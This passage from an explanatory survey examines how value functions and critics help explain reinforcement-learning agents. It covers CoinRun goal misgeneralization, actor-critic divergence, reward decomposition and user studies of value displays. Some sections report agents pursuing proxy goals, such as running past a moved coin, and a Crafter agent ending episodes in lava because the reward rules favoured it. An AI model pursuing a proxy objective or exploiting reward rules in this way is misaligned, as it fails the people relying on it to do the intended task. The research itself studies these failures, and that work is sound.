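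The researchers then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava, but no penalty for reaching the time limit. Stepping into lava now brings an immediate penalty of 2, while dying on the hundredth step from now brings a discounted penalty of about 0.74, so the agent does better by staying alive. They report that the new agent no longer ended its episodes by stepping into lava and was much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This is the best evidence that the missing penalty caused the behaviour, although the paper doesn't report how often the new agent stepped into lava.

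The better results on achievements are harder to attribute to the penalty, because the agents' learning rates also differed, and that alone can improve performance. Over 10 billion training steps, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell to zero for the new agent but by only a tenth for the original.

A developer could have found all this without a critic, by watching the recorded episodes to spot the behaviour, reading the reward rules to see why it increased the agent's reward, and retraining the agent to test that explanation. The critic's values might have given an early warning, but that depends on how rare negative values are elsewhere.

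### Counterfactual explanations of policies

Earlier counterfactual work on reinforcement learning agents mostly explained the agents' actions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first method for generating counterfactual states to Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their program looks for a minimal change to an Atari screen that would make the agent choose a different action, and a generative network draws the altered screen. In one Space Invaders example, removing an alien changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

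Olson and colleagues tested whether such images help people find a faulty agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 participants picked out the faulty agent, and none could identify the fault. After studying the counterfactual images, 27 picked it out and 60% identified the fault. The images revealed the fault because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) introduced a later image generator, whose counterfactuals also left the unseen ship in place. Olson and colleagues showed another 30 participants real screens instead, choosing those most similar to the original on which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

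*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) changes the action instead of the state. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for several more steps, and shows the result next to what the agent did. COViz uses state values only to choose which moments to show, picking those where the final states of the two paths differ most in value.

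In the main study, 115 people judged which of two things a simulated driver prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes. Accuracy was 31% among people who saw only clips of the agent's normal driving, 42% among those who saw the COViz comparisons, 45% among those who saw bar charts with a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, and 64% among those who saw both the comparisons and the charts.

A search like the one Olson and colleagues use can find a feature that nobody had thought of, whereas an expected ordering tests only what the experimenter chose to change. But the Crafter edits are exact, and the failed orderings can be counted. A generated image may show an impossible scene, such as two submarines in a game that has only one, and the viewer has to interpret it.

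Olson and colleagues left the value network for later work. Naderi and colleagues studied that network, but they don't report what the actor did in their edited states. An agent that faces a diamond but has no pickaxe should stop trying to mine it. Running the edited states through the actor would show whether it does.

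## Whether the policy acts on what the critic values

A PPO actor runs without its critic, so an agent's choices need not match the critic's estimates. Researchers compared the two in CoinRun, the platform game from the attribution experiments, by moving the coin. In ordinary levels the coin is always beside the final wall, so an agent that heads for the coin behaves the same as one that heads for the wall.

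### A coin away from the wall

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps. The actor and critic shared a convolutional network but had separate output layers. On test levels with the coin in a random but reachable place, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as reaching the end because this predicts what it does, without assuming that the network stores such a goal. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in 2% to 11% of levels ran past it less often.

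In a later version of the paper, they compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic had also learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

The high value at the end of the level is clearly an error when the coin isn't there, because an agent that has run past the coin and doesn't turn back will collect nothing, which makes the correct estimate 0. The missing effect of the coin is harder to interpret, because the correct value depends on the agent's policy. If the policy runs past most coins, a coin in the middle of a level adds little to the expected return, and even an accurate critic would hardly respond to it. The agent does sometimes hit a coin by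 accident, so a small rise would be correct, and the real critic may have shown a rise too small to detect.

Koch and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the value. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of these effects were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value), so the researchers looked only at their size. They accept that the coin may still affect the critic's value estimate somewhat.

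### Through the wall

To find out whether the actor and the critic had learned the same thing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. Koch and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with this critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. They infer that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

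The first step through the wall is weak evidence of a mismatch between the policy and the critic's values. In training, the agent also leaves its highest-valued state at the end of every successful level, because the last move earns the reward even though it leads to an end state worth 0. An agent whose networks treated the wall as a sign of the coin could therefore also step to the right.

The agent's behaviour after that is stronger evidence, because it kept going right even though no reward came and the critic's estimate was lower than at the wall. However, training episodes ended at the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic had any experience of the area behind the wall. The experiment therefore shows that they generalise differently to unfamiliar states, but not that they disagree on ordinary levels.

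Koch and colleagues analysed the critic only in CoinRun. In another of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A critic trained where keys were scarce would probably give high values to states with more keys, so this game could also be used to check whether the policy acts on what the critic values.

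### An objection to the attribution evidence

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the same project, reports an earlier attempt to read the critic using the published CoinRun network and attribution tools from 2020. The coin contributed positively to the value on an ordinary level, but generally did not on levels where it had been moved. No pattern in the network seemed to detect coins regardless of what surrounded them. The post also confirms that the published agent ignores moved coins.

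Jacob Hilton, the first author of the 2020 study, raised several objections in the comments. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from a newer version that lacks the grey squares in the corner of the screen. The moved coin therefore wasn't the only difference, and the images were less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco may have realised. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose which patterns to display and to calculate each pattern's share, so the coin pattern might have affected the value too weakly to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the patterns on ordinary levels and calculating the shares on the new ones.

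He also pointed out that a smaller share for the coin could have two causes. The early layers might detect the coin less strongly in its new place, or the later layers might give the detection less weight when computing the value. He thought both probably contributed.

Neither of the post's authors had replied in the comments by September 2025. The later version of the paper avoids the first two problems, because its agent trained on the newer version of the game and its averages use the critic's output directly, with no selection of patterns, but it doesn't settle whether the network detects a moved coin.

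### Why the two can come apart

The actor and the critic train on the same episodes but with different objectives. The critic reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the return, while PPO adjusts the actor according to the advantages. Neither objective includes a penalty for choosing a different action from the one the critic's estimates would favour.

The critic does influence the actor through the advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument" and warns that a wrong critic may push the actor in the wrong direction. But some errors in the critic do no such harm. In the basic policy-gradient method, the average update to the policy in state s is

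Σₐ π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × [estimated return after a − b(s)]

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more probable, and b(s) is a baseline, usually the critic's estimate of the current state. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that the baseline has no effect on this average. Since π × ∇log π equals ∇π, the baseline contributes −b(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a|s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and the baseline contributes nothing. If the critic's error about the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, the error makes training noisier but doesn't, on average, favour the wrong action.

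Errors about later states are more serious because they can change which action training favours. For example, two actions might bring no immediate reward and lead to states truly worth 0.6 and 0.5. If the critic overestimates the second state by 0.2, and the advantage depends only on the next state's undiscounted value, training favours the worse action.

PPO usually lies between these cases. Generalised advantage estimation multiplies the temporal-difference error k steps later by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The value of the state k steps ahead appears in two neighbouring errors with opposite signs, which leaves it with a weight of

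γᵏ λᵏ⁻¹ (1 − λ)

With λ = 1, the weight on later values is 0, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Koch and colleagues used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. With those settings, an error of 0.2 in the next state's value alone shifts the advantage by only about 0.01, but the same error in every state on a long path shifts it by almost 0.2. The actor can therefore learn to act well despite isolated errors in the critic. A reader who finds such an error can't assume that the policy shares it.

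The policy and the critic can also diverge because the agent stops visiting many states as the policy improves. The critic then gets no more data about those states, and both networks can give almost any output there without affecting training.

In CoinRun, the two targets also require different information. An agent that moves right and avoids hazards will reach the coin in any ordinary level, even if it can't recognise the end. The critic has to predict how far away the reward is, because delay lowers the value, and a wall that always stands beside the coin helps it do so. This would explain why the actor's behaviour fits "move right" while the critic's highest estimates are at the wall.

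### What a value needs and an action does not

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) makes the same point about Ninja, a game in the same collection as the newer CoinRun. It compares two levels whose opening screens have the same layout but different background colours. The best move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, with a reward of 10 at the end of each. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

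The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can only predict these values by recognising the level. In the example, it can associate a black background with a higher value than a blue one. The background has no effect on the return, so this association is useless in a new level. Raileanu and Fergus argue more generally that an agent that sees only part of a new level may be unable to predict its return but can still choose the best action. If the actor and critic share layers, learning values can make those layers encode details of the training levels, which makes the policy worse on new ones.

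One method uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, and trains the policy network to predict advantages as well as choose actions. The advantage of going right is the same in two screens with the same layout but different backgrounds, even though their values can be very different. The method also trains another network to guess, from the policy network's internal features, which of two screens came first in an episode, and trains the policy network to make that guess as uncertain as possible. This discourages the policy network from storing how many steps remain. The method set a new record on the 16 games of the Procgen collection.

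Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic store when they are separate networks. Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Suppose that every correct decision earns 1, there is no discounting, and the agent never makes a mistake. The value is then the number of parts left to inspect. The critic has to represent that number, but the actor has to detect whether the current part is defective, which the number doesn't reveal. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, so an agent given only the value could do no better than reject every part.

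Garcin and colleagues then measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. They took 4,096 time steps from the play of each trained agent and estimated what the internal features revealed about four things. The table gives the results for PPO on Procgen, as changes from a network that the actor and the critic share:

| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
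|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results fit the assembly line example. The actor's features are better for identifying actions, and the critic's are better for identifying levels and following the course of an episode. But the actor's features also contained more information about the return than the critic's did, even though they weren't trained to predict it.

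The researchers considered two explanations. The actor might have learned from the critic how to extract value information, or the agent might have visited states whose images contained more of it. To test these, they divided the information about returns in the features by the information about returns in the images. The actor retained 90.1%, the shared network 89.3% and the critic 93.7%, differences within the margin of error. The actor therefore hadn't become better at extracting value information, but the images had become more informative. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic had changed where the agent went. The advantages it set had reinforced behaviour that made its own predictions easier, and they found that this bias usually made the agent perform worse.

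The 90.1% means that an observer could learn almost as much about the return from the actor's features as from the critic's, but the actor may not use this information to choose actions. Training the PPO actor's features to reflect differences in value raised the figure to 98.6% but generally lowered performance. However, two related algorithms that regularly train the actor's features to predict values on large, varied batches of experience performed better than PPO with a shared network. The researchers think the actor benefits from value information that holds across levels and not from information tied to particular ones.

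The two papers differ on how much it helps just to separate the policy and critic networks. Raileanu and Fergus cite an earlier study in which fully separate networks trained far worse than a shared one, because the policy's training signal was too sparse and noisy to learn good features from images. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks scored higher than even a shared network with four times as many parameters. Both papers still support the view that a good policy doesn't need everything a good critic needs.

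### Searching a policy network for values

An actor that never reads the critic's output might still compute something like a value itself. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such a value in PPO agents that play Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with separate actor and critic networks, and trained two kinds of probe on each network's activations.

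The first kind of probe uses no labels. It adapts Contrast-Consistent Search, a method its inventors tested on language models' answers to yes-or-no questions. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a position is worth 0.6 to one player, it should be worth −0.6 to the other. The researchers recorded each moment of play from both sides, fed both views through the network, and trained the probe to give the two views opposite scores. A probe that scored every position 0 would also meet this condition, so they added a loss term that penalises doing so.

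The second kind of probe learned from labels, which were the critic's own value estimates. The researchers used it as a comparison.

The unlabelled probe found value-like directions in the late layers of the critic, but only with certain versions of the added term. In early layers and in the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was moving towards. Only the labelled probe found values in the policy network.

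The side the ball is on satisfies the condition perfectly. When the ball is on the near side for one player, it is on the far side for the opponent, so a score of +1 for one becomes −1 for the other. Any feature that reverses when the players swap places can also satisfy the condition, and the probe tends to find the most prominent one. The probe's failure to find a value in the policy network therefore doesn't show that the network has none. Dumas and colleagues tried to remove the ball features by adjusting the activations, but they didn't test that step thoroughly.

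The labelled probe's success is also ambiguous. Any network that plays Pong has to track the ball, and a probe can combine the ball and paddle positions to predict the critic's output, whether or not the network does so itself. Comparing it with probes trained on the raw image or on an untrained network would help show how much the probe was calculating. To show that the policy uses the value, researchers would also need to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the agent acts differently.

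This was an exploratory project, and the researchers list many gaps. They didn't measure how accurately the probes matched either the critic's output or the actual returns. The critic was also a poor standard, because its estimates stayed mostly flat until the ball had passed the agent. A reader of the post suggested moving the paddle so that it missed the ball by increasing amounts and checking whether the probe's score fell, and the researchers agreed this would be a good addition.

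One of them also proposed training a probe for single-player games to match actual returns or satisfy the Bellman equation. The same reader objected that using the true reward would be "cheating", since it mixes what will happen with what the agent expects to happen. The objection is sound if the aim is to find the agent's own estimate. In CoinRun with a moved coin, for example, a probe that accurately predicted returns would give 0 at the empty wall, where the critic's estimate is high. Garcin and colleagues also measured information about actual returns, so their 90.1% doesn't show that the actor represents any expectation.

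### When a value causes an action

Whether a value influences behaviour depends on how the agent works. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes Q-learning and its close relative SARSA as critic-only algorithms. Such an agent chooses its actions directly from the values. If someone changes the Q-values so that a different action has the highest one, a greedy agent takes that action.

For a greedy agent, only the order of the Q-values matters. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the values leaves the choice the same. The corridor agent steps forward whether its Q-values are 0.9 and 0.729 or 9 and 0.1. The order of the values explains its action, but the size of the gap doesn't. (In an agent trained with an entropy bonus, the gap matters too.)

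A critic can also affect the actions of an agent that has a separate policy, by selecting among the policy's suggestions. The text-game agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* succeeded more often this way, so its critic held information that the policy alone wasn't using. The experimenters then trained the policy to prefer the actions that the critic rated highest based on predicted next states. Through this training, the critic's estimates influenced how the policy acted even when the critic was no longer used. The policy's success rate on its own rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, while training on the majority choice among its own suggestions left it at 56.9%.

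Fox and Loewenstein describe the same role for values in policy-gradient methods, where the agent needs them to learn but not to act. They were writing about models of animal and human behaviour, where some researchers prefer policy-gradient models because these seem to do without values. Fox and Loewenstein object to the label "value-free" and point out that the immediate reward generally can't replace the return in the learning rule. In the combination lock, for instance, the first nine correct presses bring no immediate reward, so an agent that learned only from immediate rewards wouldn't learn to repeat them. They think the mistake arises because many experiments use tasks with a single choice and a single reward, where the reward and the value are the same.

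A REINFORCE agent's value estimate has been called volatile because the agent discards it after each episode. In value-based agents, the policy is the volatile part, because the agent recomputes it whenever it acts.

| Agent | Role of the value when the agent acts | Role of values in training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or SARSA | Cause: the agent compares Q-values to choose | Cause: each estimate helps set the targets for others |
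| Search program, or a policy whose suggestions a critic ranks | Cause: the values select the move | Depends on how the developer trained it |
| PPO with separate networks | Bystander | Cause: the critic sets the advantages |
| PPO with shared layers | Bystander, though the layers beneath it also feed the actor | Cause: the critic sets the advantages and shapes the shared layers |
| REINFORCE | No stored value | Cause: the return sets the update, then the agent discards it |
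| Imitation of recorded actions, with a value function that someone fits separately | Bystander | Bystander |

In the last case, the values may predict the agent's returns very well, but they have never affected its actions. The PPO rows are different because the critic helped produce the policy. However, a reader who inspects a finished PPO agent sees the final critic's values. Earlier versions of the critic trained the actor, and they may have given the same state quite different values.

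Fox and Loewenstein also argue that a policy-gradient agent is the whole learning algorithm, not just its policy network. On that view, any PPO agent that is still learning has values.

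## What people learn from displayed values: user studies

A Q-learning agent uses its learned values to choose actions, so displaying them shows a person the numbers used for each choice. Researchers have tested whether participants who see these values understand the agent. They rarely display only a single total for each action, because it doesn't show which rewards it comes from. Most often, they test a display that splits each action's value by kind of reward.

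### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves. Its Q-values show that it prefers swerving, but not whether it is heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into named types, such as progress and crashes, and the agent learns a separate value for each. The total reward is the sum of the types, so the total value is the sum of their values:

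Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The sum runs over the reward types c. Each Q_c is the discounted reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a crowded hall or take a longer route outside:

| | Delivery | Battery | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 9 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Outside | 7.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 5 |
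| Outside minus hall | −1.5 | −1 | +3.5 | +1 |

The robot goes outside because of the collision component. Without it, the hall would have the higher value, at 8 against 5.5 for the outside route. Delivery is the largest component for both routes, but it favours the hall. Someone who looked only at the values for the chosen route might wrongly conclude that the robot went outside to make its delivery.

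Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore display the differences in the bottom row as a bar chart. When there are many reward types, they shorten the chart to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the collision advantage of 3.5 is enough by itself, because the disadvantages total 2.5. They also list the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. When there is only one advantage, any single disadvantage makes it necessary, so they use the largest, which here is delivery.

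Each component, like the total, still combines the size, likelihood and delay of rewards. If we ignore delay, the −4 for collisions could be a 10% chance of a penalty of 40 or an 80% chance of a penalty of 5. The chart explains this one choice, but it doesn't show how much the robot would generally give up to avoid a collision.

Decomposition can also separate out shaping rewards, which make total values hard to compare between states. In the lunar lander game, Juozapaitis and colleagues gave separate components to the bonuses for approaching the landing pad, staying upright and so on. If the shaping has the potential-based form described earlier, its discounted sum is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so the true shaping values add up to the same amount for every action. If the estimated sums differ between actions, the estimates are wrong.

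*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic agents to help developers find out why training has failed. In these agents, the components describe the critic's estimates, and the actor may choose actions without comparing them.

### Why every component needs the same policy

The components add up to a correct value only if they all assume the same future behaviour. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), an earlier method designed to speed up learning, doesn't meet this condition. It updates each component towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,·), so each component assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that one reward.

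In CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the HRA agent failed to collect a treasure directly above it. Instead of moving up, it walked into the wall on its right until the episode ran out of time.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the treasure is worth 15, a bar of gold worth 10 is five moves away, collecting either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. HRA gives these values:

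| Action | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9.51 | 24.36 |
| One step towards the gold | 14.70 | 9.61 | 24.31 |

The treasure component is calculated as if the agent will go up after bumping into the wall, and the gold component as if it will head for the gold. The agent can't do both, but the total counts both prizes. Since the bump leaves the agent where it was, the agent repeats the same calculation and collects nothing.

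To correct this, Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same next action for every component. They find the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state, then update each component towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺). They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this method converges to the best policy and to the correct components for that policy. In CliffWorld, a version with neural networks learned components close to the true ones, while HRA's components remained far from the returns its policy earned.

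### Splitting a value by time

A total also doesn't show when the rewards will come. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are nearly equal, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, although the two futures are very different.

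Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single output with a list. The first entry is the expected reward for the next step, the second is the discounted expected reward for the step after it, and so on for N steps. A final entry covers everything later. The drone's lists are:

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down because the coins come sooner on that route. Dividing an entry by its discount gives the expected reward, so the 3.26 becomes 4. If every coin is worth 1, an undiscounted entry of 0.5 means the agent estimates a 50% chance of getting a coin at that step.

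Towers and colleagues train the list using the fact that a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move. Each entry learns from the entry before it in the next state's list, multiplied by the discount. Training only the sum of the list didn't produce the right entries, which makes sense because many lists have the same sum. For long games, one entry can cover several steps, so six entries of five steps each describe the next 30 steps in less detail. Retrained agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man came close to the original agents' scores.

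A single state value does not show when the expected rewards would arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. For the Crafter agent, a long enough sequence would show whether a value near zero meant that nothing was left to collect or that the next reward was certain but far away. The participants in the studies below saw values split by kind of reward, not by time.

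### Identifying an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out what an agent prioritises. After screening, they had 127 online participants for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

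The researchers trained agents with different rewards. The driver they called "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane, while "The Good Citizen" earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same things. Participants never saw these numbers. They saw one of four displays, which combined two choices:

- The scenes were either a random sample of the agent's play or decisive moments that a program had picked out.
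- The scenes appeared either as short video clips or as still images with bars showing the Q-value for each kind of reward.

The bars improved accuracy in both games, even though the people who saw them did not get the video. This was true whichever way the researchers chose the scenes. The evidence was stronger for Pac-Man (p < 0.001 in every comparison) than for driving (p between 0.014 and 0.018). Similar bar charts also improved accuracy in Amitai and colleagues' study of simulated drivers, described earlier.

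The gains were much less reassuring when two priorities were close. The table gives the share of participants who correctly ranked speed above lane changes for "Fast and Furious", and eating ghosts above eating ordinary pills for a Pac-Man agent trained to hunt ghosts:

| Display | Speed above lane changes | Ghosts above pills |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| Clips of decisive scenes | 26% | 30% |
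| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

Someone guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. In the Pac-Man case all four groups did worse than that, so people picked wrong answers more often than they would have if they were merely unsure about the agent.

The bars may have encouraged this. In training, the weight on ghosts was 100 times the weight on pills, but the ghost and pill components of the Q-value were nearly equal. A maze contains many pills, and Pac-Man can eat a ghost only briefly after eating a power pill, so the pills can add up to a large value even for an agent that would leave them to chase a ghost. The Pac-Man display also showed bars only for the action the agent chose, while the driving display showed them for every action. Pac-Man participants therefore couldn't subtract one action's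 bars from another's, which is the step that reveals the deciding component in the robot example.

In the Pac-Man study, the rewards didn't directly determine the agents' preferences, so Septon and colleagues decided what each agent preferred by watching several full games and looking at its actions and Q-values. Participants with bars therefore saw some of the same evidence that the researchers had used to set the correct answers, which is a weakness in the answer key. The driving study is a cleaner test because its order of priorities follows the rewards that the researchers set.

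Septon and colleagues also describe updating each component separately, as HRA does. Their agents choose by the sum of the components, so the bars show the numbers behind each choice. But the bars may include rewards the agent will never collect, because each can be based on a different future. The researchers checked that a driving agent trained this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one, but that doesn't show whether its bars are accurate.

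### Choosing which scenes to show

Nobody can review every state, so someone has to decide which ones to display. The program that picked the decisive moments, HIGHLIGHTS, uses action values to do this. Amir and Amir introduced it in 2018, and Septon and colleagues describe its original measure of a state's importance as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

the gap between the best and worst actions. For Pac-Man they used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because several of the game's nine actions are redundant and always have low values.

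The two formulas can select different scenes. Suppose the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0 in one state and 10, 6 and 6 in another. The first formula scores them 10 and 4, so it ranks the first state higher because one action there is disastrous, even though the other two are good. The second formula scores them 0.1 and 4, so it ranks the second state higher because only one action there is good. A summary made with the first formula can consist mostly of moments when the agent avoids an obvious disaster, which most agents would do whatever their priorities.

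In Septon and colleagues' studies, decisive scenes improved accuracy only in Pac-Man, and only for people without bars. For people with bars, the choice of scenes made no significant difference overall. The researchers suggest that people could answer the question so directly from the bars that the choice of scenes hardly mattered, and that drivers in the highway game behave too similarly for a summary to reveal much.

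Septon and colleagues report that HIGHLIGHTS had helped people more in two earlier studies, by Amir and Amir and by Huber, Weitz, André and Amir (2021). The 2021 study combined the summaries with saliency maps and found that the maps added little. Septon and colleagues think the maps added little because they show which parts of the screen matter but not how those parts affect the agent's choice, and because fine detail is hard to see in a moving video. Their own displays differed from the maps in both respects, so comparing the studies doesn't show which difference mattered.

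In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) chooses scenes by comparing the agent with a baseline policy. The method splits the agent's value into the reward it collects before reaching a state and the reward it collects afterwards. A state is important if switching to the baseline policy there would greatly change the later reward. The mere availability of a disastrous action doesn't make a state important, because a sensible baseline wouldn't take that action either.

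Lee argues that explanations based only on an agent's value and policy networks are unlikely to work, because people explain things by asking what would have happened otherwise, and these networks aren't built to answer that. In Lee's tests, a Q-learning agent for the game Amidar failed to generalise to edited game states. Lee seems too pessimistic about explaining an agent's priorities, since people identified these more accurately with value bars. The argument is more convincing for "what if" questions, because the agent's values may be meaningless in situations it has never encountered.

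### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

A person who can rank an agent's priorities may still be unable to predict its next move. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues measured prediction separately from understanding in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one object on the map each turn. The agent had six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one.

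One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars for each action, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded these against a list of concepts.

People who saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither display on its own produced a significant improvement over the game alone. As a group, everyone who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

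The two displays seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Predictions showed no such overall gain, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. The results depended on the situation:

- In four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw only the game predicted correctly, so there was little for an explanation to add.
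- In three decisions, the people with both displays did worst and the people with neither did best. Someone with no explanation could rely on a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", while some of those with both tried to take everything into account.
- In one decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who had seen only bars got it wrong.
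- In another, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank. Of those who predicted correctly, 68% had seen bars.

The amount of information was itself a burden. At every decision, seeing both bars and maps added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The order of the task may explain why the bars improved predictions so little. Each bar chart shows the values of the actions in one state, but participants had to predict the next move before they saw its chart. They therefore had to estimate the new values from the old ones, which is hard even for someone who understands the agent's priorities. If they had seen the chart first, they could have just picked the action with the highest total, but that would have tested only whether they could read a chart.

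### A fault that only the bars revealed

The strategy-game agent never seemed to attack a friendly object unless it had no other option, but its bars often showed heavy predicted losses from damaging friends, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this fault to the training method, a version of SARSA. SARSA learns the values of the policy that the agent follows during training, which includes random moves to explore. Late in training, about one move in ten was random, and some of these moves hit friends. The finished agent no longer made random moves, but its values still included the losses from those hits.

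For example, suppose half the objects on the map are friendly and destroying one carries a penalty of 100. Each later move has a 5% chance of randomly hitting a friend, so its expected loss is 5. With the game's discount factor of 0.9, the next three moves add 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 12, to the predicted loss. The agent will never incur this loss unless it is forced to attack a friend.

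Eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen bars. This is good evidence that value displays can reveal faults that aren't visible in behaviour, though most of the roughly 60 people who saw bars didn't mention the problem. One of the eight wrote that the agent seemed "afraid of what might happen" if a later map had many friendly forts. That describes the numbers well, but it suggests that the agent had a reason to expect losses there, when it expected them because of random moves it had stopped making.

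### Giving people the policy instead

Other user studies have examined readable policies. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for cart pole, a game in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The policies were a decision tree that compared a single feature with a threshold at each branch, a list of if-then rules, and a neural network simplified so that people could calculate its output by hand. For each policy, participants worked out which action it would take in five game states.

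Participants rated the tree and the list as easier to understand and use than the network, and they finished the task faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each measure). When they later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up if they had been given it. Ratings and times don't measure accuracy, so these results alone don't show that the people who finished quickly also predicted the right actions.

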